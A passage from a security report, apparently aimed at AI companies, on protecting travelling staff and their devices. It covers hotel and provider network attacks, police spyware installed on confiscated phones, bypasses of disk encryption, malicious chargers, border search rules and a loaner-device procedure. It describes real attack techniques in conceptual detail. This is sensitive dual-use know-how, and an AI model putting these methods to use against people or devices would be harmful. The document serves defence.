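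From 16 July, some of the pages told guests to enter a short code on Microsoft's real sign-in page. This procedure is meant for devices that can't show a normal login screen. The attackers had requested the code, so entering it signed them in to the guest's account. A passkey does not prevent this, because the sign-in page is genuine. Microsoft advises employers to switch off this kind of sign-in wherever possible.

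None of these reports lists an AI company among the victims. But the 2026 attackers collected accounts from many industries, and AI researchers also use conference centre Wi-Fi.

### Secret Blizzard: an attack from inside the provider

Microsoft's *Frozen in transit* (2025) describes attacks on foreign embassies in Moscow by Secret Blizzard, which the US government attributes to the FSB's Center 16. Microsoft observed the attacks in February 2025 and believes the campaign had been running since at least 2024. The attackers worked from inside Russian internet or telecoms providers, so they could alter traffic to and from an embassy.

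1. They put the target's computer behind a captive portal, even though the user might be at a desk in the embassy.
2. Windows tested its internet connection by requesting a Microsoft web address, and the attackers redirected the browser to their own site.
3. That site probably showed a certificate error and prompted the user to download a program to fix it.
4. The program, which Microsoft calls ApolloShadow, posed as an installer for Kaspersky's antivirus software and asked for administrator rights.
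5. If the user agreed, it installed two false root certificates, relaxed the firewall and created an administrator account whose password never expired.

A website using HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, proves its identity with a certificate, which ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. The browser accepts the certificate only if its chain of signatures leads back to an issuer the computer trusts. Root certificates identify those issuers. An attacker who controls DNS can send a laptop to the wrong server, but that server normally can't produce a valid certificate for the employer's login page, so the browser shows a warning.

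With a false root certificate on the laptop, the attackers can issue a certificate for almost any site and the browser will accept it. Their server can then decrypt the traffic, copy it and pass it on to the real site, while the user sees the usual address and no warning. Microsoft thinks this exposed most of the victims' browsing, including some session tokens and passwords. Passkeys would not have kept the tokens safe, because the sign-in still succeeds at the correct address and the attackers can then copy the token the site issues.

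The attackers can use the certificate only while the laptop's traffic crosses a network they control. The administrator account could give them another way back into the laptop.

Microsoft had not previously been able to confirm that the group could operate at the level of the provider. Based on the scale of the operation, it suspects that the attackers used SORM, Russia's official system for intercepting communications. It did not publish the number of infected computers. It also could not recover the script that ApolloShadow downloaded next, so some of what the attackers did remains unknown.

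### What HTTPS and a VPN protect

HTTPS keeps a hostile network from reading or changing a page, as long as the laptop's root certificates are sound and the user doesn't click past a warning. The network can usually still see which sites the user visits, and it can send the user to a lookalike site such as owa-ms365.com, one of the addresses used in the 2026 attacks. The owner of such a site can get a valid certificate for it, so the padlock shows only that the browser is connected to the address displayed.

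A VPN creates an encrypted tunnel from the laptop to a server that the employer controls. If all traffic goes through the tunnel, the hotel or provider sees only the connection to that server, and the employer's own DNS answers the laptop's requests. To save capacity, many companies use a split tunnel, which carries only some of the traffic. Capraro and colleagues warn that this can leave DNS requests exposed. Choosing Google's DNS servers in the laptop's settings doesn't solve the problem, because ordinary DNS requests are unencrypted and the hotel's equipment can answer in Google's place. Encrypted DNS works only if the laptop is set not to fall back to unencrypted DNS.

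Capraro and colleagues say that an always-on VPN for all traffic effectively stops the 2026 attack. It does stop redirection once the tunnel is running, but the VPN usually can't connect until the guest has completed the login page. Before that, the laptop checks for a login portal over unencrypted HTTP. SANS Internet Storm Center explains that this check can't use HTTPS, because the portal has to replace the response with its own page, which would fail certificate validation. Microsoft found that both Secret Blizzard and the 2026 attackers used this check to deliver malware.

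An employer can block all other traffic until the VPN connects, but it has to make an exception for the hotel's login page, which the attackers may control. Opening that page in a window that can't download files would reduce the risk. Microsoft suggests considering a company-managed travel router, which can join the hotel's network and set up the VPN tunnel before the laptop connects to it. Someone still has to complete the hotel's login, preferably on a device with no access to company systems.

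A VPN also doesn't protect against malware that the employee has already agreed to run. The malware runs on the laptop, so it can read files before the VPN encrypts them, and it may even send them out through the VPN tunnel.

Kaspersky (2014) advised travellers to check that the right company had signed any update. Checking for a signature alone would not have been enough, because DarkHotel's backdoors were signed too. The group had copied real certificates with weak 512-bit keys. Breaking such a key took two weeks and cost about $5,000 in 2010, and by late 2012 one estimate put the cost at $150 or less. A rule never to install anything a web page offers is easier for staff to follow, and the employer can deliver updates itself.

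Removing administrator rights from employees' accounts would have stopped them from approving ApolloShadow's certificates, but the program could still have downloaded and run its next script. Application allowlisting could have blocked ApolloShadow before it started.

The laptop's VPN does not protect the phone either. A mobile carrier can read ordinary text messages, including one-time login codes, and can tell roughly where the phone is.

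### How the usual advice performs

Common advice for travellers is to avoid hotel Wi-Fi, connect their laptop through a phone hotspot and keep a VPN on. The table compares this advice with the four campaigns.

| Campaign | Avoid hotel Wi-Fi | Use a phone hotspot | Use an always-on VPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkHotel | Works only if the guest also avoids the cable in the room | Keeps the laptop off the hotel's network | Protects traffic, but the false update can appear before the VPN connects |
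| APT28, 2016 | Keeps the laptop away from an attacker on the same Wi-Fi | Same benefit | Protects passwords in transit, but not against a fake update that the user installs |
| CaptiveCrunch, 2026 | Works if the traveller also avoids conference centres and similar networks | Avoids the compromised equipment | Stops later redirection, but not malware from the login page |
| Secret Blizzard | No help, because the attack happens at the provider | No help if the provider is a local carrier under state control | Protects traffic once connected, but the false portal can appear first |

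A hotspot replaces the hotel's equipment with a mobile carrier's. If the carrier is trustworthy, this is much safer for the traveller, because someone who has broken into the hotel's network can't reach the connection. For this reason, Microsoft recommends hotspots and mobile data rather than public Wi-Fi in its advice on the 2026 attacks.

Where the state controls the mobile carrier, attackers can target a laptop connected through a phone just as they would one on the hotel network. The carrier handles all of the laptop's traffic and usually answers its DNS requests, so it can send the laptop to a false portal. Microsoft's warning about Moscow covers local telecoms services as well as internet providers. With a foreign SIM card, the traveller's home carrier may handle the DNS requests, but the protection is only partial because the phone still connects through the local carrier's masts and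 equipment.

For Moscow, Microsoft recommends sending all traffic through an encrypted tunnel to a trusted network, or using a provider that the state doesn't control, such as a satellite service. The employer should set up the VPN before the trip with the server's certificate built in, so that an attacker can't use a false root certificate on the laptop to impersonate the server. A state can also block VPN connections, and an employee whose VPN won't connect should stay offline rather than connect without it.

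Employers also need a plan for laptops that come back infected, as the US government employee's did in 2016. They can examine a laptop before it rejoins the company network, or issue a loaner for the trip so that the employee's usual laptop stays at home.

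## Unattended and confiscated devices: the NoviSpy case and attacks on disk encryption

A secure connection doesn't protect a device that someone else is holding. In February 2024, Serbian traffic police stopped the journalist Slaviša Milanov, took him to a police station for alcohol and drug tests, and had him leave his phone at reception. When he got it back, its Wi-Fi and mobile data were off, and it contained spyware that no researcher had described before. Amnesty International's *A Digital Prison* (2024) describes how officers infected his phone and those of activists. Amnesty believes these are the first cases in which forensic evidence shows police unlocking a phone with an extraction tool and then installing spyware on it.

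None of the known victims works in AI, but an employee who hands over a phone at a border or leaves a laptop in a hotel room gives an attacker the same opportunity.

### How officers infected the phones

The extraction tool came from Cellebrite, an Israeli company that sells equipment to police for unlocking phones and copying their contents. Norway had paid for it as aid to Serbia's interior ministry.

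Milanov left his phone at about 11:10. Amnesty International found that a program on the phone crashed at 11:31 in a way that Amnesty associates with Cellebrite's unlocking exploit. By 11:53 the officers seem to have had the passcode. They installed two apps over the next 25 minutes, and at 12:40 one of them tried to contact its server. The officers then appear to have copied the phone's data before returning the phone about an hour later.

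Amnesty named the spyware NoviSpy. One of its two apps collects call records, contacts and text messages, and can record through the microphone. The other tracks the phone's location, copies files, uses the camera and takes screenshots. On one activist's phone, the investigators recovered screenshots of emails and of Signal and WhatsApp messages.

Officers did not always need Cellebrite to unlock a phone. In October 2024, an activist from the organisation Krokodil met Serbia's security agency, the BIA, to discuss an incident at its office. The officers asked the activist to restart the phone, supposedly to make sure it wasn't recording, and the activist drew the unlock pattern in a room full of cameras. The phone then stayed in a jacket outside the interview room. Someone who apparently knew the pattern connected the phone to a laptop and, three minutes later, had installed and enabled the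 spyware.

An attempt to infect a phone that August seems to have failed. An officer asked the environmental activist Ivan Milosavljević Buki to play a video on his phone, then walked out with the phone still unlocked. Google's Play Protect, which checks apps on Android phones, required the PIN or a fingerprint to install an unknown app, and the officer had neither. That leaves three confirmed infections, although the report's summary gives the number as four.

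### How Amnesty identified the tools and the operator

The investigators found a file called "falcon" on Milanov's phone. An identical file was on the phone of another activist, whom officers had openly ordered to unlock it for a search. A leaked Cellebrite manual mentions a process with the same name.

The evidence against the BIA is also strong. NoviSpy sent stolen data to an internet address in the small range used for the BIA's public website. Citizen Lab had linked the same address to a BIA employee years earlier, and the spyware's settings contained a phone number that appears to belong to that person. Several infections happened during interviews with BIA officers. The BIA did not answer Amnesty's questions, and Amnesty could not determine who wrote the spyware.

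Each copy of NoviSpy carried a user number. A copy from 1 October 2024 had number 621, and one from early November had 644, which suggests that the operators prepared more than 20 copies in about a month. They may not have used all of them, and some may have been for ordinary criminal investigations.

Cellebrite said that its products do not install malware. This is compatible with Amnesty's findings, because officers could have installed NoviSpy by hand once the phone was unlocked. In February 2025 the company suspended some of its Serbian customers, but infections continued. SHARE Foundation's *Students and Opposition Politicians Targeted by Spyware* (2026) describes a new version of NoviSpy on two phones. Police had earlier confiscated one of the phones from a student they were questioning. Amnesty's security lab found that the developers had rebuilt the spyware to make it harder for experts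 to detect.

### Why a phone is safer off than locked

A phone encrypts its storage and needs keys to read it. When the phone starts, most of those keys are unavailable until the owner enters the passcode, a state called "before first unlock". Once the owner has entered the passcode, the phone keeps many of the keys in memory, even while the screen is locked, so that apps can work in the background. An attacker who exploits a flaw in a phone in this "after first unlock" state may be able to read its data without learning the passcode.

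Switching the phone off clears the encryption keys from memory, so an attacker has to find the passcode as well as an exploitable flaw. The automatic restarts in GrapheneOS and Android's Advanced Protection have the same effect.

Extraction tools may be able to guess a short passcode quickly. The phone's hardware normally limits the rate of guesses, but the tools can get around this limit on some models. Leaked Cellebrite documents from April 2024 list phones with the same make of chip as Milanov's among those whose passcodes its tool can guess, even if the phone was off. At a hypothetical ten guesses a second, a tool would need at most 17 minutes for a four-digit passcode, 28 hours for six digits, and about 12 million years for ten random letters and digits. Amnesty therefore advises people at risk to use a long passphrase, turn off face and fingerprint unlocking, and power the phone down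 before a border crossing or a possible arrest.

Milanov says he had switched his phone off. The main text of Amnesty's report accepts this, but an annex describes the phone as already unlocked since startup. Amnesty International's *Cellebrite Zero-Day Exploit Used to Target Phone of Serbian Student Activist* (2025) has clearer evidence that a student's phone was off. He turned off his Samsung when he entered a Belgrade police station in December 2024, and its logs confirm the time. Officers turned it on again and connected a Cellebrite adapter, which posed as a webcam, sound cards, a mouse and a touchpad to trigger zero-days in the phone's USB software. Cellebrite's code had full control of the phone four minutes after the adapter connected, and the screen was unlocked within 13 minutes.

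The officers then tried to install an app, but the phone required a PIN or fingerprint, which apparently stopped them. Google fixed the first of the USB flaws in February 2025. Blocking new USB data connections while a phone is locked, as GrapheneOS does, gives an attacker far less opportunity to use flaws like these.

### Three ways into an unattended laptop

A powered-off laptop may be less secure than a powered-off phone. Many Windows laptops encrypt their disks with Microsoft's BitLocker and keep the key in a security chip called a trusted platform module (TPM). By default, the chip releases the key at every startup if the startup software looks unchanged. Anyone who turns on the laptop can therefore unlock its disk, and only the login screen then protects the data.

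On some laptops the TPM is a separate chip, and the key travels to the processor over wires on the circuit board. Someone who opens the case and touches a probe to those wires can read the key, as hardware security researcher Thomas Roth demonstrated in 2024. If the owner has set a startup PIN, the chip does not release the key until someone enters it. A TPM inside the main processor has no exposed wires to tap.

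Attackers can also get around disk encryption through direct memory access (DMA). To move data quickly, ports such as Thunderbolt let accessories read and write the computer's memory without going through the processor. A sleeping or locked laptop still holds its disk key in memory, so an attacker can use a malicious accessory to search for the key or disable the lock screen. In his 2020 Thunderspy research, Björn Ruytenberg of Eindhoven University of Technology opened a laptop, reprogrammed its Thunderbolt controller and got past the lock screen this way. Newer laptops can confine each accessory to its own part of memory. Shutting down fully, rather than closing the lid, removes the key from memory.

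An attacker can also change the software that runs before the disk is unlocked. In 2009 the security researcher Joanna Rutkowska replaced the program that asked for a disk password with one that recorded it. She called this an "evil maid" attack because the attacker, like a hotel maid, enters the room more than once, first to install the program and later to collect the password. A startup PIN is no defence by itself, because the victim types it into the false program. Verified startup helps by running only software with a valid signature, and the TPM can withhold the disk key if the startup software has changed.

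| Attack | Demonstration | Time and equipment | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the key on its way from the TPM | Roth, on an older Lenovo laptop | 43 seconds, with a device costing under $10 | Startup PIN |
| Direct memory access | Ruytenberg, on laptops with Thunderbolt | About five minutes, with about $400 of equipment | Port protection and full shutdown |
| Altered startup software | Rutkowska, against the TrueCrypt encryption program | A minute or two, with a USB stick | Verified startup |

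Researchers achieved these times after preparing for a particular target. An intruder facing an unfamiliar device model would need longer, but would have an hour or more while the owner is at dinner or in a conference session.

Recent Macs avoid some of these weaknesses. Their security processor is part of the main chip. If FileVault, Apple's disk encryption, is turned on, unlocking the disk after a full shutdown requires a password.

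### BitLocker bypasses in 2025 and 2026

Even with all these defences, a Windows laptop's security depends on the rest of Microsoft's software. On 12 May 2026 a researcher published YellowKey, a working attack on Windows 11 and recent versions of Windows Server, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It exploits the Windows Recovery Environment, a built-in repair system. Ars Technica's *Zero-day exploit completely defeats default Windows 11 BitLocker protections* (2026) reports that the attack opens the encrypted drive within seconds.

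The security firm Eclypsium (2026) says the attacker needs only the laptop and a USB stick. Verified startup would probably not help, because the recovery tools are genuine Microsoft software. PC Gamer (2026) reported that Microsoft had confirmed the flaw and criticised the researcher for publishing the attack, but had no fix at the time. Microsoft released one in June, about four weeks after publication.

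Many defenders responded by turning on the startup PIN. The researcher says an unpublished version of YellowKey defeats the PIN too, but outsiders can't check this without seeing that version. Separately, *Bypassing BitLocker Encryption Via Physical Technique* (Okinishi, 2025) describes a way around the PIN that requires the attacker to take the laptop apart.

Two more bypasses became public in 2026. In February, the Canadian researcher Pierre-Nicolas Allard-Coutu combined off-the-shelf hardware with an unknown firmware flaw to get past BitLocker on Windows 10 and 11, according to The Daily Perspective's *Physical Attack Bypasses BitLocker on Windows 10 and 11 PCs* (2026). Microsoft's July updates addressed the other flaw, which exposes the system drive to anyone with physical access to the computer. Cyber Security News' *Windows BitLocker 0‑Day Vulnerability Allows Hackers to Bypass Security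 Feature* (2026) reports that Microsoft had seen no attacks using this flaw and considered them less likely than attacks using other flaws.

A startup PIN is still worth using because it takes only a few seconds and stops the easiest attacks. But four bypasses in nine months suggest that an intelligence service could well have an unpublished one. An employer should install every update before a trip and assume that a state could read whatever is on the disk. Full access to the disk may also let an intruder add a program, so a laptop can be dangerous even if it held nothing worth copying.

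### Hostile charging ports

Travellers are often warned about juice jacking, an attack in which a public USB charger copies data from their phones. Phone makers responded years ago by requiring the user's approval before a phone shares data with a computer. *ChoiceJacking* (Draschbacher, Maar and colleagues, 2025) showed that a malicious charger could give that approval itself.

In one version of the attack, the charger first poses as an input device, such as a keyboard, which phones accept without user approval. It uses this connection to pair the phone with a second input device over Bluetooth. The charger then switches to posing as a computer and requests access to the phone's data, which the Bluetooth device approves in a fraction of a second.

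The attack works only when the screen is unlocked, according to heise online's *ChoiceJacking*. The charger can time the attack by measuring how much power the phone draws, which CyberInsider reports can reveal when the owner is on a call. Apple, Google, Samsung and all but one of the other manufacturers the researchers contacted acknowledged the attacks and began adding protections.

There is very little evidence that juice jacking happens in practice. Communications of the ACM's *Juice Jacking* quotes a March 2025 warning from the US Transportation Security Administration against plugging phones directly into airport USB ports. But the Federal Communications Commission, which has also warned about juice jacking, says it knows of no confirmed case. The Serbian police did attack phones through their USB ports, but only after taking them from their owners. Carrying a charger or a power bank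 is cheap enough to be worthwhile anyway, but keeping control of the phone is much more important.

### Massistant: copying phones in China

Police can also copy a phone's data without leaving spyware on the phone. Lookout (2025), a phone security company, analysed Massistant, an Android app that Chinese police use with desktop software. They need physical access to the phone to install it. The app then requests access to location data, text messages, images, audio and contacts, and can click through some security prompts by itself. It also collects messages from Telegram, Signal and Letstalk, a Taiwanese chat app.

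Massistant normally deletes itself when someone unplugs the phone. Some people in China have asked on internet forums about finding it afterwards, probably on phones where the deletion had failed. Finding the app is good evidence that someone has copied data from the phone, but an owner who doesn't find it can conclude almost nothing. Lookout did not find that Massistant could send data once the phone was disconnected from the desktop software. This makes it less intrusive than NoviSpy once the phone is returned, although the police keep what they have already copied.

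The app's signing certificate names the developer as Meiya Pico, a Chinese company with about 40% of the country's digital forensics market, since renamed SDIC Intelligence. The Hacker News (2025) notes that pictures on the company's website show iPhones connected to its equipment, which suggests that it can extract data from them too.

Lookout's samples date from mid-2019 to early 2023, so the current version may do more. The company also mentions anecdotal reports of Chinese police examining business travellers' devices, and cases where researchers found hidden surveillance software on phones that police had returned. Lookout doesn't say how common either is, and it sells protection against such tools. Still, border officials in many countries can legally search devices, and an AI company can't expect a traveller to refuse.

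### Seals, safes and keeping the device close

A tamper-evident seal over a laptop's screws can reveal that someone opened the case. Roth and Ruytenberg both had to open it, as would anyone using the PIN bypass that Okinishi describes. The seal does not prevent any attack, and it would not reveal one that used YellowKey, which needs only a USB stick. A skilled intruder may also be able to replace a standard seal. Glitter nail polish is harder to reproduce because it dries in a random pattern, but the employee has to photograph it before leaving the room and check it against the photo afterwards.

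Sealing the whole laptop in a numbered bag is better, because the bag also covers the ports. The laptop should be fully off first. A broken bag is a sign that someone may have touched the laptop, but not of what they did, so the employer has to decide in advance that the employee will stop using the laptop if the bag is broken.

A hotel safe deters opportunistic theft but offers little protection against a state. Hotels need a way to open safes when guests forget their codes, and an intelligence service may be able to get help from the staff. The guest would also see no sign that an ordinary safe had been opened. Putting the sealed bag inside the safe helps against theft and may also reveal a more capable intruder.

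Carrying the device at all times prevents every attack in this section that depends on the owner being elsewhere. It fails when an official demands the device, but the owner at least knows that it has left their hands. In Serbia, Milanov and the Krokodil activist both asked Amnesty for help because they knew when officers could have reached their phones and they noticed something odd afterwards.

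An employee whose device comes back from an official should treat it as compromised, even if it seems to work normally. The device should stay switched off and out of meetings until a specialist examines it. As after a remote attack, the employer has to end the employee's sessions and replace passwords. Cellebrite sells a product that uses passwords and tokens from a phone to copy data from the owner's online accounts, so the police may be able to keep collecting work data after they return the phone. Amnesty recommends that developers tie tokens to the device's hardware.

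## Loaner devices for travel: the European Commission and other employers

A loaner device, also called a burner, is a clean phone or laptop that an employer issues for a trip and then wipes or discards. An official who copies or infects it gains much less if it holds only what the traveller needs for that trip. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the European Commission was giving burner phones and basic laptops to some staff travelling to the United States. The Irish Times (2025), which carried the story, said the aim was to avoid espionage and that the Commission had traditionally reserved the measure for trips to China. heise online's *Data security on US trips* also lists Ukraine, because of the risk of Russian or Chinese spying there.

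### What the Commission said had changed

The report relied on four people familiar with the guidance, which went to commissioners and senior officials attending the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. On 14 April the Commission's spokesman, Balazs Ujvari, denied that it had told staff to use disposable phones on missions to the United States. LaPresse's *EU Commission use of disposable phones in US missions never indicated* (2025) quotes him as saying no travel sheet or other document contained such an instruction. He said the Commission had recently updated its travel advice for several countries to reflect changes in how it communicates and a general rise in cybersecurity threats.

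OAIMA's *EU Confirms Issuing 'Burner Phones' to Top Officials* (2025), a reposted news item, reports that a spokesperson confirmed the Commission gives burner phones to top officials. The spokesperson said the practice was not new and had nothing to do with a recent assessment of the risks of visiting the United States.

Both statements can be true, since officials may have burner phones available without a written order to use them. Four anonymous sources and a spokesperson disagree about whether the Commission now treats a trip to Washington like a trip to Beijing, and their accounts don't settle the question.

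Other organisations use parts of a full loaner procedure, which keeps data out of reach during a trip and treats the devices as unsafe afterwards. Some Japanese companies have taken the first precaution by telling employees not to take their smartphones from Japan on business trips to China. The White House took the second when journalists travelling with President Trump had to put phones they had used in China into signal-blocking bags, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Air Force One journalists required to surrender phones over espionage fears*.

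### What US border officers may search

Loaners also limit what a traveller exposes in a lawful search. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Border Search of Electronic Devices* (2026), a directive in force since 1 January, applies to people entering or leaving the country. It covers devices including phones, laptops, flash drives, SIM cards and smartwatches, and divides searches into two kinds.

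| | Basic search | Advanced search |
|---|---|---|
| What officers do | Look through the device | Connect equipment to copy or analyse its contents |
| Grounds | None required | Reasonable suspicion of a breach of the laws the agency enforces, or a national security concern |
| Approval | None required in advance | A senior supervisor, or a more senior official if the only ground is national security |
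| Searches, October 2025 to June 2026 | 47,517 | 4,564 |

Officers who connect equipment only to get past a password or encryption are still carrying out a basic search, so they need no suspicion. They may read only what is on the device and may not deliberately open information stored only on a remote server. They normally ask the traveller to switch off the device's network connections before the search. Officers can therefore see whatever the traveller has downloaded. If a mail app keeps the last month's messages on the phone, an officer can read them in airplane mode.

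Officers must treat business information as confidential, but they can still search it. They search partly to find export-controlled information and stolen company secrets, so source code on an AI engineer's laptop could interest them. The agency may take up to 21 days after a search to decide whether to keep what it found.

Travellers may not be able to watch border officers search their devices. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported*, a log of changes in US border policy, describes a lawsuit by Wilmer Chavarria, who runs a school district in Vermont. He says agents promised not to look at student data and then searched his devices out of his sight, so he doesn't know what they viewed or copied. If this happened to an AI company's employee, the company would have to assume the officers had seen everything on the device.

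Such searches are rare but increasing. Officers searched 55,318 devices in the 2025 fiscal year, 17.6% more than the year before. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *U.S. border device searches near record high*, citing data obtained by CBC News, reports a further 32% rise in the first three quarters of fiscal 2026. The table shows the searches from those three quarters, which total about 52,000 if the two counts don't overlap.

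The agency processed more than 419 million travellers in fiscal 2025 and sent about 3% of them for a second inspection, according to *Navigating US Border Searches of Electronic Devices*, a guide for Chinese companies by the law firm Steptoe. There was one device search for every 7,600 travellers, or about one for every 230 people sent for a second inspection if every search took place there. US citizens owned about a quarter of the devices searched in 2025, and Freedom of the Press Foundation notes that the searches fall disproportionately on non-citizens. The average therefore probably understates the risk for a foreign researcher who works at an American AI company and travels often.

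Federal appeals courts have mostly sided with the government. In July 2026 the Fourth Circuit allowed border agents to search phones by hand without any suspicion, Cope and Castillo (2026) report in *The Fourth Circuit Says Border Agents Can Search Your Phone By Hand*. They wrote for EFF, which had filed a brief in the case. The Second Circuit reached a similar result in September in *United States v. Alisigwe* (2026). Officers in that case had scrolled through a traveller's phone and photographed its contents, so a search by hand can also leave the government with copies.

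Seven U.S. appeals courts allow warrantless phone searches at the border, while the Fourth and Ninth Circuits require a warrant in at least some circumstances. In August the Supreme Court docketed a petition from George Anibowei, an immigration lawyer whose phone has been searched by officers at least five times. In late October, commentators were still urging the Court to take the case.

### What an employee can refuse, and at what price

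A traveller can decline to give US border officers a password. Berardi Immigration Law's *CBP Devices* warns that refusing may lead to a longer inspection or the loss of the device. Officers should normally hold a device for no more than five days and give its owner a written receipt, but their superiors can extend this limit, according to EB5 Insights' *CBP Electronic Device Searches at the Border* (2026).

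US border officers can't refuse entry to US citizens who decline a device search, though they may keep the device indefinitely, according to PetaPixel's *Electronic Device and Smartphone Searches at US Border Hit Record High* (2025). Non-citizens who decline risk being turned away.

Unlocking a loaner reveals only the data for that trip, and if it is lost, the company loses only a replaceable device. An employer can therefore tell staff in advance to comply with a lawful demand to unlock the device or hand it over. Otherwise, an employee on a visa may have to choose between protecting company secrets and getting back to their home and job.

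Erasing a device during an inspection is riskier than refusing to unlock it. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project cites a New York Times report on Samuel Turnick, a US citizen. When officers at Atlanta airport asked for his phone, he gave them a password that wiped it, and prosecutors charged him with obstruction, a felony. The case is one of the first known of its kind.

The case also shows why it is risky for employers to erase a phone remotely while officers are holding it. Closing the traveller's accounts on the company's servers is safer, because it leaves the phone's contents unchanged. A loaner avoids most of this problem because the sensitive data was never on it.

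### China's inspection rules

Two sets of rules from China's Ministry of State Security, in force since 1 July 2024, specify how its officers may inspect electronic devices. Radio Free Asia's *New rules let China's state security police check people's devices* reports that officers can collect text messages, emails, group chats, documents, images, recordings and log records. They may ask questions after showing a police identity card, and may collect evidence if at least two officers show their cards.

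Inspections need approval from superiors at the municipal level or above, according to Chinascope's *Warrantless Phone Searches Allowed Under New Chinese National Security Regulations*. Approval from a superior in the same service is a weaker check than a court's decision. The ministry said the rules would regulate its officers' work and protect the legitimate rights of individuals and organisations, the state-run Global Times reported.

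The rules cover state security work, not routine border control, but Chinascope reported that customs officers in Shenzhen and Shanghai had already begun random checks of arriving travellers' phones and laptops. An AI company should assume that its employee will have to unlock the device and that officers will be able to copy everything on it, since Chinese police already have extraction tools.

A work chat app would be particularly risky to have on the phone, because one group chat can hold months of a research team's discussions, including messages from colleagues who did not travel.

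### A loaner procedure, step by step

The following procedure puts together the defences against hostile networks, border searches and attacks on unattended devices.

1. List what the trip requires. The traveller and a manager choose the files, contacts and services, leaving out anything the company couldn't accept a foreign government reading. For some trips a phone is enough.
2. Set up the devices from scratch. The employer installs current software on a recent phone and laptop, sets a startup PIN on the laptop, removes administrator rights, allows only approved programs and sets up an always-on VPN. It enrols the phone in device management before turning on Lockdown Mode. It does not restore a backup of the traveller's usual phone, which would bring back old messages and passwords.
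3. Record the starting state. Staff save a list of programs and settings, note the serial numbers and photograph the seals over the laptop's screws. Inspectors will need these records for comparison later.
4. Create accounts for this trip only. The traveller gets a temporary email address and a hardware key that works with no other account. Browser syncing stays off, because it could copy saved passwords onto the loaner.
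5. Limit access on the server. The temporary account opens one mailbox and one folder of chosen files. It can't reach code repositories, internal chat or model weights, and can't approve anyone else's access. The employer also blocks the traveller's usual account until the trip is over.
6. Protect the devices on the way. The traveller switches them off before each border and carries them at all times. Where the mobile carrier is trustworthy, the traveller uses a phone hotspot instead of hotel Wi-Fi. If an official takes a device, the traveller stops using it and tells the employer as soon as possible.
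7. Hand everything back before connecting it to a home or office network. Nobody copies files from the loaner with a USB stick. If the traveller suspects that the phone is infected, they save a diagnostic file before switching it off.
8. Inspect the devices. Specialists compare them with the records from before the trip and look for known spyware.
9. Wipe or destroy them. Reinstalling the software removes most malware, but some can survive in firmware, the low-level software built into a device's components. If a device stayed with the traveller on a low-risk trip, the employer can wipe it and keep it for future travel. If an official held it, or someone may have reached it in a hotel room, destroying it after the inspection is safer.
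10. Close the temporary account and end its sessions. The traveller also changes any other password they typed on the loaner, including private ones. Nobody now has a legitimate reason to use the temporary account, so an attempt to sign in to it is a strong sign that someone stole its credentials.

The fifth step matters most, because a tired employee can ignore a written rule but can't get past a block on the server.

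### A conference talk, some email and one code review

Suppose a researcher is giving a talk abroad and needs slides, email and a way to review one urgent change to the company's code. The slides are easy to handle. The loaner carries a finished copy without speaker notes or spare slides, which often contain unpublished results, so it holds only slides the audience will see anyway.

An automatic reply from the traveler's usual email address refers senders to a colleague at home. The colleague forwards urgent messages to the temporary address after deleting any earlier messages quoted in them. A thief who gets into the temporary mailbox then finds a few dozen messages instead of several years of them.

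Someone at home should do the code review if possible. If only the researcher understands the code, a colleague can copy the changed lines, with just enough surrounding code to understand them, into the travel folder. The researcher writes comments, and the colleague approves the change from a normal account. If 150 lines have changed in a repository of two million, a thief sees roughly those 150. But even a few lines can contain a valuable technique, in which case the review has to wait or go to someone else.

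If a researcher signs in to their usual work account on a loaner laptop that has malware on it, the intruder can copy the new session token, even if the researcher signed in with a hardware key.

| | With the temporary account | After signing in to the usual account |
|---|---|---|
| Slides | The finished talk | Drafts and unpublished results in shared folders |
| Email | Messages forwarded during the trip | The researcher's whole mailbox |
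| Code | The lines under review | Every repository the researcher can open |
| Impersonation | Messages from a temporary address | Messages from the researcher's real address, informed by internal chat |
| When access ends | When the trip's account closes | When the company notices or the session expires |

Signing in to an account can expose data even if nobody has attacked the laptop. Mail and code programs may download messages and code to the disk, where a border officer could read them on the researcher's way home. If the employer has blocked the usual work account, the sign-in fails. A private Apple or Google account can similarly bring photos, contacts and saved passwords onto a loaner phone. Private accounts are harder to control, so the employer has to explain the risk and restrict them in the phone's settings where it can.

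### Objections to loaners

An almost empty phone may make a border officer suspicious. US travellers must present their devices in a condition that allows inspection, but the devices don't have to hold any particular amount of data. A loaner with an itinerary, slides and a working mailbox looks less odd than a blank one. If an officer asks, the traveller should say truthfully that the employer issues devices for travel, and a letter from the company can support this. Fake personal data on the phone would be much harder to explain.

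If a company gives loaners only to staff who can access model weights, carrying one can also show a foreign intelligence service whom to watch. Issuing loaners for every trip to certain countries avoids this, but it requires more devices and more work from the security team.

A more serious problem is that staff may take their own phones anyway. SC Media's *Secret Service lax phone security puts leaders at risk, report finds* (2026) reports that an inspector general's review found more than 15,000 instances of US Secret Service agents communicating with colleagues' personal phones during protective events. Thirty employees had claimed expenses for using personal phones on foreign assignments, and many said they needed them on nearly every assignment.

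*Secret Service phone security lapses put US officials at risk, watchdog says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agents' official phones lacked key capabilities, so carelessness alone does not explain why they used other phones. An AI researcher whose loaner can't show a map, call a taxi or reach their family will also use another phone. The employer should put those functions on the loaner and ask the traveller to leave their private phone at home. If the traveller does bring it, it should hold no work accounts and be kept out of work conversations.

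There is little evidence that loaners reduce compromises. The Commission's practice shows only that an employer considers them worthwhile. Comparing travellers who carry loaners with those who don't could mislead, because loaners often go to the people most likely to be targeted, who might suffer more attacks than other travellers even if the loaners helped.

Infections are also too rare for one company to measure whether loaners reduce them. Suppose that 0.7 in every 1,000 ordinary phones became infected on a trip, borrowing the rate that iVerify found in its corporate sample, and that loaners halved this. Even a company that found every infection would need about 67,000 trips with each kind of phone to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

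Loaners limit what an attacker can reach, even if they don't reduce infections. An attacker may infect a loaner as easily as any other phone, but can't copy files that were never on it or use accounts that it can't access. This benefit disappears if travellers work around the rules, but an employer can measure workarounds much more easily than infections. It can count how often staff try to sign in to their usual accounts while abroad, and ask them after each trip what they couldn't do with the loaner.

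## Keeping code and weights off laptops with remote development

Remote development keeps sensitive files off laptops during everyday work, as a loaner does during a trip. The code stays and runs on a company server, and the engineer's laptop serves as a screen and keyboard. A thief would find little company data on the laptop. But an intruder who controls it while the engineer is working can still use the engineer's access, and only limits on the company's servers can stop them from copying model weights.

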